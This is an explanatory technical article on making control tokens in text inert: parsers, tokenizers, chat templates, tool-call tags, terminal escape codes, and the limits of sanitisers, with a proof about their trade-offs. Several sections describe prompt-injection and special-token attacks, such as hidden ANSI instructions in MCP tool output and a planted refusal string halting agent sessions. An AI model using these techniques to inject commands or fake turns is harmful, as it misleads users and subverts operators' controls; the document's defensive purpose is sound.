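# Making control tokens in text inert, and the limits of string-level sanitisation

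## How a piece of text comes to be read as a command

A control token is a string, such as a keyword or a tag, that some reader of a text treats as a command or a boundary. Software built on large language models, which produce text by continuing the text they receive, relies heavily on control tokens. One marks the start of a user's message, another launches a web search, and another ends the run. Ordinary prose passes through the same stream and sometimes contains a control token too, because someone quoted or explained the token or an attacker planted it.

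Sanitising a text means rewriting it so that the control tokens in it no longer have any effect, and a function that does this is called a sanitiser. String-level sanitisation changes only the characters in the text, not the programs that read them. Much of its appeal is that it takes a few lines of code and needs no changes to anyone else's software. How much protection it gives depends on what reads the text afterwards.

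### Commands and content in one channel

Telephone engineers call it in-band signalling when control information travels over the same channel as the content. The best-known case is the American phone network of the 1960s. Playing a 2,600 Hz tone into an AT&T pay phone let the caller phone for free, and Bruce Schneier (2024) recounts in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* that a plastic whistle that came with a breakfast cereal made the right sound. The switches acted on the tone whoever produced it, because nothing in the sound identified its source. AT&T could change the tones, make them more complex or try to keep them secret, but the weakness remained until Signaling System 7, a 1980s standard, moved the commands to a separate channel.

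Many computer formats still carry commands and text in the same stream of characters. Under SMTP, the protocol that carries e-mail between servers, a line containing only a full stop marks the end of the message. The receiving program has only the characters to go by, so if someone types such a line in an e-mail, the program will treat it as a command unless the sender's mail program alters the line first.

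A command can be mistaken for content, or content for a command. *Don't say "Jehova" to an LLM*, a 2025 article by CERT.at, Austria's computer emergency response team, describes the first mistake: people typed processing instructions into a field meant for content, and the instructions could end up printed on a T-shirt. The second mistake is more dangerous, and a small invented example shows how easily it happens.

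Suppose a harness, the software that builds a language model's prompts, reads its output and carries out its commands, ends the session whenever a message from the model contains the string @@END@@. Hardly anyone writes that string in ordinary prose, but a user might ask the model to write the manual for the harness. On the first page, the model writes, "To close a session, the model sends @@END@@." The harness's parser, a program that searches text for control tokens and acts on them, finds the string and closes the session. The manual is unfinished, and the user can't ask the model to continue.

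This failure is an accidental activation, in which a parser carries out a command that the text only mentioned or quoted. Nobody attacked the system, and the model made no mistake, since a manual that left out the command would be a bad one. CERT.at imagines the same problem with dictation software. Someone dictating the software's manual has to say "delete last word" aloud and have the phrase appear on the page, without losing the word before it.

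### Using a word and mentioning it

The parser misses what philosophers of language call the use-mention distinction. In "Bananas have a peel" the speaker uses the word to talk about fruit, while in "'Bananas' has 7 letters" the speaker mentions the word to talk about the word itself. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) gives these examples and traces discussion of the distinction back to Alfred Tarski in 1931 and W. V. Quine in 1940. A model that sends @@END@@ because it has finished its work is using the control token, whereas the manual mentions the token to describe it.

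A string match returns 1 if a message contains @@END@@ and 0 if it does not, so it returns 1 for both the farewell and the manual. A more careful parser could ignore the string inside quotation marks or act only when it stands alone on the last line. Such rules reduce accidents, but a manual may well print the command on a line of its own as an example. A user might also ask, "Which string closes the session? Reply with the string only." The correct answer is then identical to the seven-character message the model sends to close the session. The two cases differ in the conversation that came before, so no function of the message alone can separate them.

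A reader that takes meaning into account can do better but still makes errors. Gligorić and colleagues tested this on counterspeech, replies that repeat a hateful or false claim in order to reject it. They asked three OpenAI models whether a given post used the harmful language or mentioned it. GPT-4 had the lowest average error, but it still mistook 20% of the mentions of hate speech and 23% of the mentions of misinformation for uses. Prompts that explained the distinction reduced errors on the content-moderation tasks that depend on it. GPT-4 is an old model, and social-media posts are very different from control tokens, so the percentages are weak evidence of how a current model would read a manual. The researchers also point out that people writing informally often leave out the quotation marks or italics that would signal a mention, a difficulty that applies to control tokens too.

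### Where "defang" comes from

The usual remedy is to alter the mentioned command just enough that the parser ignores it, which security people call defanging. An early example is Hardin (1998), *Re: Eudora executes (Java) URL*, a message to the Bugtraq security mailing list. John Hardin had written a mail filter that looked for ONLOAD, an HTML attribute that makes a program run a script as soon as it opens the page, and renamed it DEFANGED-ONLOAD. A mail program has no instruction by that name and ignores it, but a person reading the source can still see what the original was. Dominique Unruh showed in the same thread that if a tag carried the attribute twice, the filter renamed one copy and left the other active.

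The word then came to be used mainly for web addresses. Analysts who report on malware have to name the sites that spread it, but mail programs, chat clients and PDF viewers turn anything that looks like an address into a live link. *Safe and Reversible Sharing of Malicious URLs and Indicators* (Grimminck, 2026), an Internet-Draft and therefore a working document, not a standard, describes how an accidental click can expose the analyst's network address and employer, start a malware download, or alert the attackers to the investigation. Some mail systems fetch links automatically to scan them, so the exposure can happen without a click. Analysts therefore write evil[.]example for evil.example, and "hxxp" for "http". People wrote the second substitution in so many ways ("h**p", "hXXp") that software could no longer reliably reverse it, and Grimminck proposes a single form with square brackets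 throughout.

Defanging a control token means rewriting it so that the parser no longer recognises it as a command but a person can still tell what it was. The rewritten token is inert. The rewriting is also reversible if the original text can always be recovered. In the manual, @@END@@ might become @@-END-@@, and the session would stay open.

Unlike readers of a malware report, who are better off without a working link, readers of the manual need the exact string. If they copy @@-END-@@ into a program, it won't end anything. Defanging also has to leave the real command intact. If a harness defanged every @@END@@ before its own parser ran, the model could never close a session.

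### Three readers of the same text

A parser in the harness compares characters against a rule in its source code. The rule may be one exact string, or a pattern that also covers variants such as lower-case letters. Anyone who has the code can work out in advance whether a rewritten string will still match. The tokenizer and the language model also affect what a text does, but they work differently from the parser.

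A tokenizer converts text from characters into a series of numbered units, called tokens, before a language model processes it. Common words have a token each, and longer words are split into several. The model's developers also set aside some numbers, called reserved identifiers, for control tokens. In the training data, these tokens appear at the real boundaries of conversations, so the model learns to treat them as boundaries.

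Whether a marker in a text becomes a reserved identifier depends on the tokenizer's settings. Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, gives an example from Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. With the default settings, the marker that opens the assistant's turn becomes the single token 32001. With one option switched on, the same characters become six ordinary tokens (529, 29989, 465, 22137, 29989 and 29958). Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, describe the equivalent marker in the Qwen3 models, a twelve-character string that can also reach the model as one reserved token or as six ordinary ones. Both versions decode to the same string, so an engineer can't tell them apart by inspecting the request or the log.

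Reserved identifiers are used mainly in chat templates. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that the model receives a chat as a single sequence of tokens, rather than as separate messages, and continues it. The chat template is the pattern of control tokens that marks the system, user, assistant and tool messages within that sequence. OpenAI (2025) documents the harmony template used by its gpt-oss models. Suppose a user asks "What is 2 + 2?" The sequence starts with token 200006, which opens a message, followed by the word "user". Token 200008 ends this heading, and the question follows as ordinary tokens. Token 200007 closes the message. Another 200006 and the word "assistant" follow, and the model continues from there. A user who could insert 200007 and 200006 into the question could close their own message early and open another under a different role.

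Templates differ between models. Hugging Face shows two models that descend from the same base model but mark their turns with different strings. One puts a pair of tags around each user message, and the other uses a label for each speaker. A sanitiser written for one model's control tokens can therefore miss all of another's.

Finally, a language model responds to what a text means, not to a fixed list of strings. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models infer who is speaking largely from how a passage sounds, even when the role marker around it indicates someone else. This complicates defanging, because a defanged command is supposed to remain recognisable to a person, and a capable model can usually recognise what a person can. Changing @@END@@ to @@-END-@@ prevents a match in a parser that searches for the exact string, but a model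 that finds @@-END-@@ in its prompt may still take it as a request to stop.

### Into the prompt and out to the parser

Text reaches these readers by two routes. Untrusted text, such as a web page, an e-mail or a user's message, goes into a prompt, which the tokenizer and then the model read. Generated text goes from the model to the harness, whose parser scans it for commands. The @@END@@ accident happens on the second route.

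In *Little Bobby ‹|endoftext|›*, the security researcher Carlini (2023) describes having GPT-4 write code that dealt with the tokenizer of an older model, GPT-2. Partway through its answer, GPT-4 produced the marker that ends a document, then wrote about obesity, a subject Carlini had never raised. He guesses that the chat software stopped only at a different marker, the one that ends a conversation, so the model kept going and started a new document on a random subject. When Carlini typed the end-of-document marker into his own message, it was as if it were not there. He had to get the model to write the marker itself to trigger the fault, which he did by asking it to remove spaces. The system evidently guarded against the marker in user input but not in the model's output. Carlini reported the bug to OpenAI, which was not worried about anyone exploiting it.

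Whether a harness treats a marker in the model's output as a command depends on whether it checks token numbers or characters. In the harmony format, token 200002 marks the end of the model's answer and token 200012 marks a tool call, and the harness should stop generating at either. A model explaining the format can spell out the same markers in ordinary tokens, and a harness that checks only the numbers will keep generating. A harness that decodes the output and then searches the text cannot distinguish the spelled-out markers from the control tokens, because both decode to the same characters.

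The two routes are also connected. In a conversation of several turns, the harness puts the model's earlier replies into the next prompt, so text that went to a parser returns as input for the tokenizer. OpenAI's instructions account for this by having the harness replace the final "finished" marker with the ordinary end-of-message marker before storing a reply. A sanitiser on only one route will miss text that arrives by the other.

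### The comparison with SQL injection

In August 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by Willison, complained that tokenizers look for control tokens in any string they receive. He said this convenience leads to security holes "equivalent to SQL injection attacks", which exploit one of the oldest faults in web software. Programs query databases in SQL, and a query puts text between single quotation marks. In CERT.at's example of a search for a restaurant by name, "Zur Post" causes no trouble, but the apostrophe in "Fred's Pizza" closes the quotation early, and the database tries to parse the rest of the name as part of the query. An attacker can type an apostrophe on purpose and follow it with commands of their own.

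The comparison with SQL injection fits the tokenizer well. Programmers prevented SQL injection by passing the user's text to the database separately from the query, so the database could not treat an apostrophe in that text as syntax. The tokenizer option in Willison's example works in much the same way, by splitting a marker in untrusted text into six ordinary text tokens.

Prompt injection is an attack in which untrusted text in a prompt gets a language model to follow instructions that its operator never gave. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that the two attacks differ in an important way. A database engine handles data and instructions differently, and a good fix for SQL injection enforces that difference. A language model only predicts the next token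 from all the tokens so far, and David C concludes that prompt injection may never be completely preventable. CERT.at adds that software can detect a piece of SQL or Python and make it inert, whereas almost any English sentence could be an instruction to a model. For example, "Please end the session now" contains no control token for a sanitiser to find.

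## Finding every parser that will read the text

A defanged @@END@@ is inert only for a parser that searches for @@END@@. The same message may also pass through a tool-call parser, a terminal and a tokenizer, each with commands of its own, so the work starts with a list of readers. To make the list, an engineer follows one message from its source to the last program that reads it:

1. Choose a message and note where it comes from, such as a model's reply, a web page or a user's upload.
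2. Trace every copy. Programs display text, log it, store it in a conversation history and pass it to other programs.
3. For each program that reads a copy, find the code or documentation that decides what counts as a command. Record the commands, the matching rule, and how the program treats capitals and white space.
4. Record what happens if the program finds a command that the text only mentioned.
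5. Do the same for whatever that program writes, until no copy goes any further.

### Matching rules

The loosest rule matches a control token anywhere in the text, which is how a sentence in the manual closed the session. A parser that checks only the start of each line would ignore that sentence but act on a code example that shows the token on its own line. Line rules are common in older protocols such as SMTP. GitHub Actions, which runs automated jobs for software projects, also takes commands from lines in a job's log.

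A whole-message rule acts only when the message contains nothing but the token. It ignores the token in the manual, but still treats a correct answer that consists of the token alone as a command. If the command is in a structured field, such as the name of a function the model has called, the parser checks that field instead of searching the prose.

How a parser treats case and white space limits which rewrites will make a token inert. Changing @@END@@ to @@end@@ fails if the parser ignores case, and changing it to @@ END @@ fails if the parser removes spaces before comparing.

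### A stop word in AutoGen

AutoGen is an open-source framework for running several agents as a team. One of its stop conditions, TextMentionTermination, ends a run when a chosen word appears in a message. In Microsoft's tutorial *Termination*, one agent writes a haiku about Paris and a second criticises it, with instructions to respond with APPROVE once the poet has addressed the feedback. In the first example, the harness only counts messages, so after the critic writes APPROVE, the poet thanks it and the conversation continues to the message limit. In a later example, the harness also searches for the word, and the run ends as soon as the critic writes it.

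An older version of the code, in Microsoft's *Source code for autogen_agentchat.teams._termination*, looks for the stop word with Python's substring test, which is case-sensitive and ignores word boundaries. If the stop word is APPROVE, "Approve" doesn't match, but "I can't APPROVE this yet" and "DISAPPROVE" do. This version checks messages from every participant. The tutorial's logs list the user's task among the messages, so a task such as "Write a haiku about the word APPROVE" would end the run almost at once.

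The current version, documented in Microsoft's *autogen_agentchat.conditions*, has an optional setting called "sources" that limits the search to messages from named agents. If a harness names only the critic, the user and the poet can mention APPROVE without ending the run. But if the critic writes "I will say APPROVE when the first line has five syllables", the run still ends with the line unfixed. By default the condition checks everyone's messages, so the inventory should record the settings a harness passes as well as the condition it uses.

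AutoGen also has a condition that ends the run after an agent executes a function with a given name. Because this condition checks a structured field, the critic can write "approve" in its comments without ending the run.

Microsoft has stopped adding features to AutoGen but will still supply bug fixes and security patches, according to VentureBeat's *Microsoft retires AutoGen and debuts Agent Framework to unify and govern*. The AutoGen project page sends new users to the successor, Microsoft Agent Framework. Existing harnesses that rely on the stop word will probably keep it for some time.

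### Tool calls and reasoning blocks

Many models call tools by writing tagged text that the server or client interprets as a call. *Better Models Worse Tools* (2026) describes this method as "rather crude in-band signalling". In vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models, the parser for the Hermes format searches the model's whole reply for an exact match of the opening tool_call tag. It then tries to read everything from there to the closing tag, or to the end of the reply if no closing tag follows, as JSON, which must contain a function name and arguments. Only the text before the first opening tag goes into the visible answer.

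The effect of a mention therefore depends on what comes after it. If a manual prints a complete example call, the parser turns it into a real one, and the rest of the page disappears from the answer. The parser doesn't check whether the example is in a code block or whether a tool with that name exists. If the manual only names the tag in a sentence, the text after it is not valid JSON, and the parser returns the whole reply as ordinary text. This is harmless unless the reply also contains a genuine call, which is then returned as text too.

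vLLM uses different code when it streams a reply, sending it piece by piece as the model writes. The streaming code sends the text before the opening tag and then looks for a function name. If the manual only names the tag, the code finds no function name and never sends the rest of the page. The streaming code also announces a call as soon as it finds a name, before the JSON is complete, so it can start a call that the non-streaming code would have rejected. The inventory therefore needs separate entries for the parser's streaming and non-streaming code.

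Reasoning blocks cause similar trouble. Many models write their reasoning between two tags before they answer, and the server separates it from the answer. vLLM does this with code shared across such models. The parser in vllm-mlx, a related server for Apple computers, treats everything before a closing tag as reasoning even if the reply has no opening tag, because the opening tag may be in the prompt. If a model replies without reasoning and writes the closing tag while explaining what it does, the parser treats the explanation up to that tag as reasoning, which many chat programs hide.

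A parser can make a false match even when nobody is writing about the tags. Modular, a company that makes software for running models, warns in its documentation that a prompt can contain closing tags from the assistant's earlier turns. A parser that scans such a prompt from the beginning finds an old tag and treats the new reasoning as already finished. For chat templates that put these tags in every turn, Modular advises developers to consider only the most recent tag.

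vLLM's reasoning parser for Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, accepts markers with spaces between their parts, because decoding can put spaces there. Adding a space in one of those places therefore doesn't make a marker inert. When a request offers no tools, the tool-call parser doesn't run, and the reasoning parser has to remove the remaining markers itself. So the set of parsers that read the text can change from one request to the next.

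The order in which the parsers run also matters. Dynamo, NVIDIA's serving software, can separate out the reasoning first and then look for tool calls in what remains, so an example call inside the reasoning never reaches the tool-call parser. But if a stray closing tag splits the reply in the wrong place, the tool-call parser receives the wrong text.

### Terminals

A terminal displays text and also takes commands from it. These commands, called escape sequences, start with an invisible byte (hexadecimal 1b) and change colours, move the cursor or clear the screen. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting models to outside tools. In April 2025, Trail of Bits' *Deceiving users with ANSI terminal codes in MCP* reported that, in tests, version 0.2.76 of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent for the terminal, did not filter escape sequences from MCP tools' descriptions or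 results.

Trail of Bits wrote a tool that returned a bland description of the user's computers, including a claim, in white text on a white background, that the Windows machine had to download Python packages from a particular address. The user saw nothing unusual, but the model read the hidden text and recommended the address. In other examples, Trail of Bits moved the cursor back so that a fake security report overwrote a malicious instruction, and made a link whose visible address differed from its real destination.

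Trail of Bits suggests replacing every 1b byte with a placeholder character before the text reaches the terminal. This has very little effect on ordinary mentions of escape sequences, because a manual normally spells out the invisible byte in visible characters, such as a backslash followed by x1B, which a terminal displays like any others. Replacing the byte protects the screen and makes the hidden sentence visible, but the model still reads that sentence, so a user has to notice it.

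### Strings that a provider reserves for testing

Some commands are meant for a parser outside the harness. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a developer documentation page, provided a special string for testing. Sending it as a prompt triggered a refusal, so developers could check that their program handled refusals properly without writing a prompt that broke the rules.

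The string also worked when it arrived inside other text. Frichette's *Claude Magic String Denial of Service* lists retrieved documents, tool outputs and shared chats among the places an attacker could plant it. If the harness stored the conversation and sent it again with each request, one copy would make every later request fail until someone removed it. *The Refusal String Attack* (2026), an AI agent's account of its own case, reports that someone put the string on the agent's Wikipedia talk page and that every scheduled session that fetched the page failed.

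Olejnik's *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches* gives an example of a failure that is harder to notice. An automated assessment reads a design document that contains the string, perhaps in a footer or a pasted log. The run ends before any checks are made, and the record can look like a normal completion. According to Anthropic, a refusal arrives as a successful response, so monitoring that counts only errors could miss it.

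According to Frichette, Anthropic had patched the behaviour by May 2026, and the string no longer triggers a refusal. Anthropic's current documentation doesn't mention it. An inventory should therefore date each entry, particularly those for services the engineer doesn't control.

### Paths that a sanitiser misses

OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, included a sanitiser for Anthropic's test string. According to a coding session published on Traces, the sanitiser was meant to keep attackers from poisoning session transcripts with the string. Such a sanitiser has to cover the stored history as well as the current prompt. If it rewrote only new messages, a copy already in the history would reach the model unchanged and the next request would fail.

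GitHub's MCP server, github-mcp-server, had a gap of this kind. The server lets a model read material from GitHub, where outsiders can post on public projects. In 2025 a developer with the username SamMorrowDrums wrote a requirement to filter hidden characters from any text that the server's tools return from issues, pull requests, discussions and comments. The filter was meant to make a prompt injection attempt visible to a user who checks the agent's actions before approving them, not to prevent the injection. But a 2026 change to the server concerned read paths that returned comment text unsanitised.

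A comment can reach the model by several routes, and each route has to call the filter. The written requirement mentioned comments, so forgetting that they were untrusted doesn't explain the gap. A user who relied on the filter would have had no warning that a hidden instruction could still arrive in a comment. An attacker who found the filter on one route could post the same text where another route would pick it up.

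A search for unsanitised paths works better if it starts from every function that can put text in front of the model and traces the text backwards to see whether it has passed through the sanitiser. Searching the code for calls to the sanitiser finds only the paths that already have it. Where the design allows it, sending all tool results through a single exit makes this easier to check, because the sanitiser then applies to new tools automatically.

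### How the CWE catalogue classes these faults

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a public catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses. Its closest entry to this problem is MITRE's *CWE-150*, which covers escape, meta and control sequences and is a special case of CWE-138, on special elements in general. *CWE-150* describes a product that takes input from one component and fails to neutralise sequences that the next component could interpret as commands. This definition places the fault in the program that passes the text on, so a team can't rule out the weakness without knowing what reads the text next.

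Sanitising text for only one of its readers can backfire. In a case recorded by MITRE, a program asked the user for permission to open a file and removed escape sequences from the name it displayed, but not from the name it used. The user could therefore approve one file and give access to another.

Version 4.20 of the catalogue, released in April 2026, added advice on language models to CWE-150. MITRE gives a "High" effectiveness rating to removing escape codes from a model's output before a terminal displays it, for example by allowing only printable characters and chosen white space. It rates removing the codes from the tokenizer's vocabulary as "Limited", because a model could still assemble a code from several tokens.

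This advice doesn't cover the reserved identifiers in chat templates. *Improper Neutralization of Reserved Special Tokens in AI Instruction Streams* (stevechristeycoley, 2025), a submission to the catalogue dated 11 December 2025, proposes an entry for them and for tool-call markers. In one example, a user asks a model to repeat a string exactly. The string contains tool-call tags around a database command that adds an employee. Nothing happens when the string enters the prompt, but if the model repeats it, the parser that reads the output may carry out the command. An inventory of parsers that stopped at the prompt would miss this one. The CWE project's tracker lists the submission as in initial review.

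### The inventory for the @@END@@ harness

Suppose the harness from the manual example runs in a terminal and gets its replies from a model on the user's own server. The server first splits the reply at the closing tag to remove the reasoning, then applies the streaming version of the Hermes parser. The stop parser searches the visible answer for @@END@@. The harness displays and logs the answer, then stores it for the next prompt.

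On the manual's first page, only the stop parser finds a command. Later chapters on tools and reasoning could trigger other parsers, so the inventory lists every parser. Their order also matters, because if the stop parser searched the raw reply, the model could end the session by writing @@END@@ in its reasoning while still planning the page. A harness that used a hosted model would need another row for any strings the provider reserves.

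| Reader and the text it receives | Commands | Where they match | Case and white space | Harm from a false match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning parser: the raw reply | Closing tag of the reasoning block | Anywhere | Exact | The text before the tag disappears from the answer |
| Tool-call parser, streaming: the reply without its reasoning | Opening tool_call tag, then a function name and arguments | Anywhere | Exact tag; spaces and line breaks allowed around the JSON | An example call runs, or the page stops at the tag |
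| Stop parser: the visible answer | @@END@@ | Anywhere | Exact | The session closes with the manual unfinished |
| Terminal: the visible answer, and the log if someone opens it there | Sequences starting with byte 1b | Anywhere | The byte has no upper or lower case | Text vanishes, or other text overwrites it |
| Tokenizer: the stored answer in the next prompt | Chat-template markers | Anywhere, if the settings allow it | Depends on the tokenizer | Part of the manual becomes a false turn |
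| Language model: the next prompt | Any request, including a mention of @@END@@ | No fixed rule; depends on meaning | Small changes may make no difference | The model stops early or follows an example |

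## Choosing how to rewrite a command word

The inventory records what each parser searches for. An engineer then has to decide what to replace a match with, and each option has a different drawback for later readers of the text.

Suppose a user asks the model about the @@END@@ harness, and a tool fetches the finished manual page, which says, "To close a session, the model sends @@END@@." Suppose also that the stop parser searches tool results as well as the model's replies. Every @@END@@ on the page is content, so a sanitiser can rewrite them all without disabling the command that the model itself sends.

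### Six rewritings of @@END@@

The table shows how each rewriting works against the stop parser, which looks for the exact string anywhere in the text. Inserting a character has two rows because visible and invisible characters affect people differently. A rewriting counts as reversible here only if someone can recover the original from the rewritten text alone.

| Rewriting | What replaces the token | Inert | Reversible | Readable |
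|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete it | Nothing: "the model sends ." | Not always | No | No |
| Replace it with a placeholder | [command removed] | Yes | No | Shows a gap, but not which command stood there |
| Insert a visible character | @@-END-@@ | Yes, if repeated until no match remains | No | Yes |
| Insert an invisible character | @@END@@ with a zero-width space before the E | Yes, if repeated until no match remains | No | Yes, but nobody can see the change |
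| Substitute look-alike characters | ＠＠END＠＠ | Yes | No | Yes, but the change is easy to miss |
| Wrap it in quoting | `` `@@END@@` `` | No, because this parser ignores quoting | Yes, if the sanitiser always adds a pair of marks | Yes |
| Encode it with an escape character | `~1~1END~1~1` | Yes | Yes | Only after decoding |

Deleting a command word leaves a sentence that no longer answers the user's question, and can join the text on either side into a new command. Deletion works better on characters that mean nothing to a person. Zscaler's *Output Sanitization* describes how the security company's MCP server cleans every tool result, because an attacker could hide instructions even in the description of a network rule. The server deletes zero-width characters and the controls that reverse text direction, and a reader loses very little.

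A placeholder at least shows the reader that something is missing. When a sanitiser in the template package of Go, a programming language, rejects an unsafe value, it prints ZgotmplZ instead. According to the source code, Go's developers chose this string because it is not a keyword in any programming language, has no special characters, and is odd enough that a developer who finds it on a page can look it up.

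Zscaler uses a less conspicuous placeholder. A Markdown code block can carry a label, normally the name of a programming language. If the label contains a word such as "system" or "assistant", which a model might take for a chat role, Zscaler changes the label to "text". People also use "text" as a label themselves, so a reader can't tell whether the sanitiser changed it.

Inserting visible characters, such as the hyphens in @@-END-@@, leaves the command recognisable, and a careful reader may work out that the hyphens don't belong there. A zero-width space is invisible, so someone who copies the token from the page gets a string that looks correct but doesn't work, and a search of the manual for @@END@@ finds nothing. Full-width at signs (＠), which East Asian typesetting uses, cause the same trouble, although a reader might notice the wider spacing. A later program may also turn look-alikes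 back into ordinary characters.

Quoting leaves the token unchanged, so a reader can copy it and a search will find it. Quoting only works if the parser has a rule for it. For example, LiquidJS, which fills in web-page templates, prints template commands between `{% raw %}` and `{% endraw %}` instead of carrying them out. The stop parser has no such rule, so it would close the session even if the token were quoted.

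Quoting also fails if the text contains the mark that ends the quotation. Atlassian's *Code suggestions with triple-backticks* reports this bug in a code review tool. A reviewer can suggest replacement text, which the tool stores between two lines of three backticks. If the replacement contains its own code block, that block's backticks close the suggestion early, and the rest ends up in the comment. GitLab's *Fixes diff suggestions on markdown code blocks* fixes the same bug by choosing the number of backticks based on the content. A sanitiser that quotes text this way should use a longer run of backticks than any in the text.

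### Three properties that no sanitiser combines

The table's answers depend on one parser and one sentence. Stating the properties formally shows what a sanitiser can achieve on all texts.

Let P be a parser, and let P(t) be the list of commands it finds in a text t. A text is active if P finds at least one command in it. A sanitiser s turns every text t into a text s(t).

- s is inert if P(s(t)) is empty for every text t.
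- s is reversible if it is one-to-one, meaning that two different texts never give the same result.
- s is transparent if s(t) = t whenever P(t) is empty.

A sanitiser that goes through a text only once can fail to meet the requirement "for every text". Suppose it works from left to right and changes each @@END@@ to @@-END-@@. On the input @@END@@END@@, it changes the first seven characters and finds no match in the remaining five, END@@. The result is @@-END-@@END@@, and its last seven characters are a working command. Repeating the pass until the parser finds no commands solves this. The repetition must end, because each pass breaks at least one match and the added hyphens can't create new ones.

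Any two of the properties are easy to combine. A sanitiser that returns every text unchanged is reversible and transparent. The repeated hyphen rewriting is inert and transparent, since it changes only texts that contain @@END@@. The escape in the last row of the table is inert and reversible.

No sanitiser has all three if any text is active. To see why, suppose that s has all three, take an active text a, and let b = s(a).

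1. Because s is inert, P(b) is empty.
2. Because s is transparent and P(b) is empty, s(b) = b.
3. So s(a) and s(b) are both equal to b.
4. But a and b are different texts, since P finds a command in a and none in b.
5. Two different texts therefore have the same result, and s is not reversible, which contradicts the assumption.

In the example, a is the sentence with @@END@@ and b is the sentence with @@-END-@@. A chapter on defanging might well print @@-END-@@ as an illustration. The sanitiser doesn't change that chapter, so a program that later removes the hyphens will restore a page that originally contained @@END@@ but damage the chapter.

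The proof assumes nothing about how s works, and P can be any rule that depends only on the text. So a cleverer pattern or a better choice of inserted character won't avoid the problem. The argument applies to every active text, so a sanitiser that is inert and transparent loses information each time it rewrites one.

An engineer therefore has three choices. The sanitiser can lose information, as it does when it adds hyphens. It can alter some harmless text, as the escape does when it rewrites an e-mail address for containing an @. Or the harness can store extra information outside the text, such as a list of the positions where the sanitiser added hyphens, so that a program can use the text and the list to restore the original. A yes-or-no flag would not be enough for a page that originally contained both @@END@@ and @@-END-@@, because the program would not know which hyphens to remove.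 The list helps only programs that receive it, and it is lost when someone copies the page into an e-mail.

### An escape that decodes correctly

An escape character gives the character after it a special meaning. The scheme below comes from IETF's *JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Pointer*, a 2013 standard for naming a place inside a JSON document. A JSON Pointer separates names with slashes and uses the tilde as its escape character, so a slash within a name becomes `~1` and a tilde becomes `~0`. For @@END@@, the scheme escapes the at sign instead of the slash.

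Encoding replaces every `~` with `~0`, and then every `@` with `~1`. Decoding replaces every `~1` with `@`, and then every `~0` with `~`.

| Original | After `~` becomes `~0` | Encoded, after `@` becomes `~1` | After `~1` becomes `@` | Decoded, after `~0` becomes `~` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `@@END@@` | `@@END@@` | `~1~1END~1~1` | `@@END@@` | `@@END@@` |
| `~1` | `~01` | `~01` | `~01` | `~1` |
| `~@` | `~0@` | `~0~1` | `~0@` | `~@` |

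Encoded text contains no at signs, so the stop parser can't find @@END@@ in it. The encoding is reversible because its first step puts a 0 after every tilde in the original, so any `~1` in the encoded text must have come from an at sign.

The order of replacements matters in both encoding and decoding. For example, the text `~1` encodes to `~01`. A decoder that replaces `~0` first turns this into `~1`, then replaces the `~1` with `@`, which was not in the original text. The IETF warns against this mistake.

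In the harness, the faulty decoder could turn harmless text into a command, rather than just get one character wrong. A manual page that explains the escape might contain `~1~1END~1~1`, which the encoder turns into `~01~01END~01~01`. The correct decoder restores the original string, but the faulty one produces `@@END@@`, which works as a command for any parser that reads the decoded page.

If the encoder does its steps in the wrong order, two different texts can end up with the same encoding, and no decoder can tell which was the original. For example, an `@` becomes `~1` and then `~01`, which is also the encoding of the text `~1`. Apache Johnzon's *Class JsonPointerUtil*, the documentation of a Java library that implements the standard, specifies handling the tilde first when encoding and last when decoding.

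A correct encoder always writes 0 or 1 after a tilde. The IETF standard treats a tilde followed by anything else as an error. A decoder for @@END@@ should do the same, because a sequence such as `~5` means that the text was damaged or never encoded.

Some formats escape a character by doubling it, as SQL does with a single quotation mark inside a string. *RFC Errata*, the list of reported errors in internet standards, includes a 2014 proposal by David Phillips to use doubled slashes in JSON Pointer. He found the tildes "weird and confusing" and cited SQL as a precedent, but the reviewer rejected the proposal. Doubling would not help with the stop parser, because @@END@@ would become @@@@END@@@@, which still contains the command. It works only if the parser implements the doubling rule, whereas `~1~1END~1~1` is inert even in a parser that does not implement the escape.

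The harness must decode each encoded text exactly once, after the stop parser has searched it. If it never decodes the text, the user sees `~1~1END~1~1`. If it decodes the text twice, the second pass turns a restored `~1` into an at sign, which is the same mistake the faulty decoder makes.

### GitHub's sanitiser for model output

GitHub Agentic Workflows, a working example of these choices, runs AI agents on software projects to do jobs such as sorting bug reports and reviewing proposed changes. The agent has no permission to write to the project. As GitHub's *Safe Outputs* explains, it files requests, such as one to post a comment, and a separate job with the necessary permissions sanitises the text and posts it. GitHub treats an @ and a user name in this text as a command to notify that person, and certain phrases as commands to start other automated jobs.

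The sanitiser quotes user mentions, changing @user to `` `@user` ``, which GitHub displays as code and doesn't treat as a mention. It leaves the name alone if the person is a collaborator on the project or already involved in the discussion, for example as the author of the bug report. Whether a mention stays active therefore depends on information that is not in the text. The job that posts the comment looks up the collaborators, so the agent never needs credentials for the lookup.

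The rule for bots is looser. By default, the sanitiser leaves the first ten occurrences of names such as @copilot unchanged and puts backticks around the rest. This limits how many automations one message can set off, but it doesn't make the message inert. A team that wants no accidental triggers has to set the limit to 0.

The sanitiser skips a bot's name if it already has backticks around it, which is a small instance of the proof. With the limit at 0, @copilot and `` `@copilot` `` both come out as `` `@copilot` ``, so nobody can tell which one the agent wrote. Adding a second pair of backticks to names that already had one would have kept the two distinct, but it would also have altered harmless text.

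GitHub also puts backticks around phrases such as "fixes #123", which link a text to a bug report. GitHub's *Security Architecture* lists this among the changes made to text before it reaches the agent. For outgoing text, a workflow that creates bug reports has an option to do the reverse and strip the backticks from recognised closing phrases. This helps if the model has formatted a real command as code. But it also removes the protective backticks when a report only explains the phrase, so the option suits workflows that often close issues and rarely describe how to close them.

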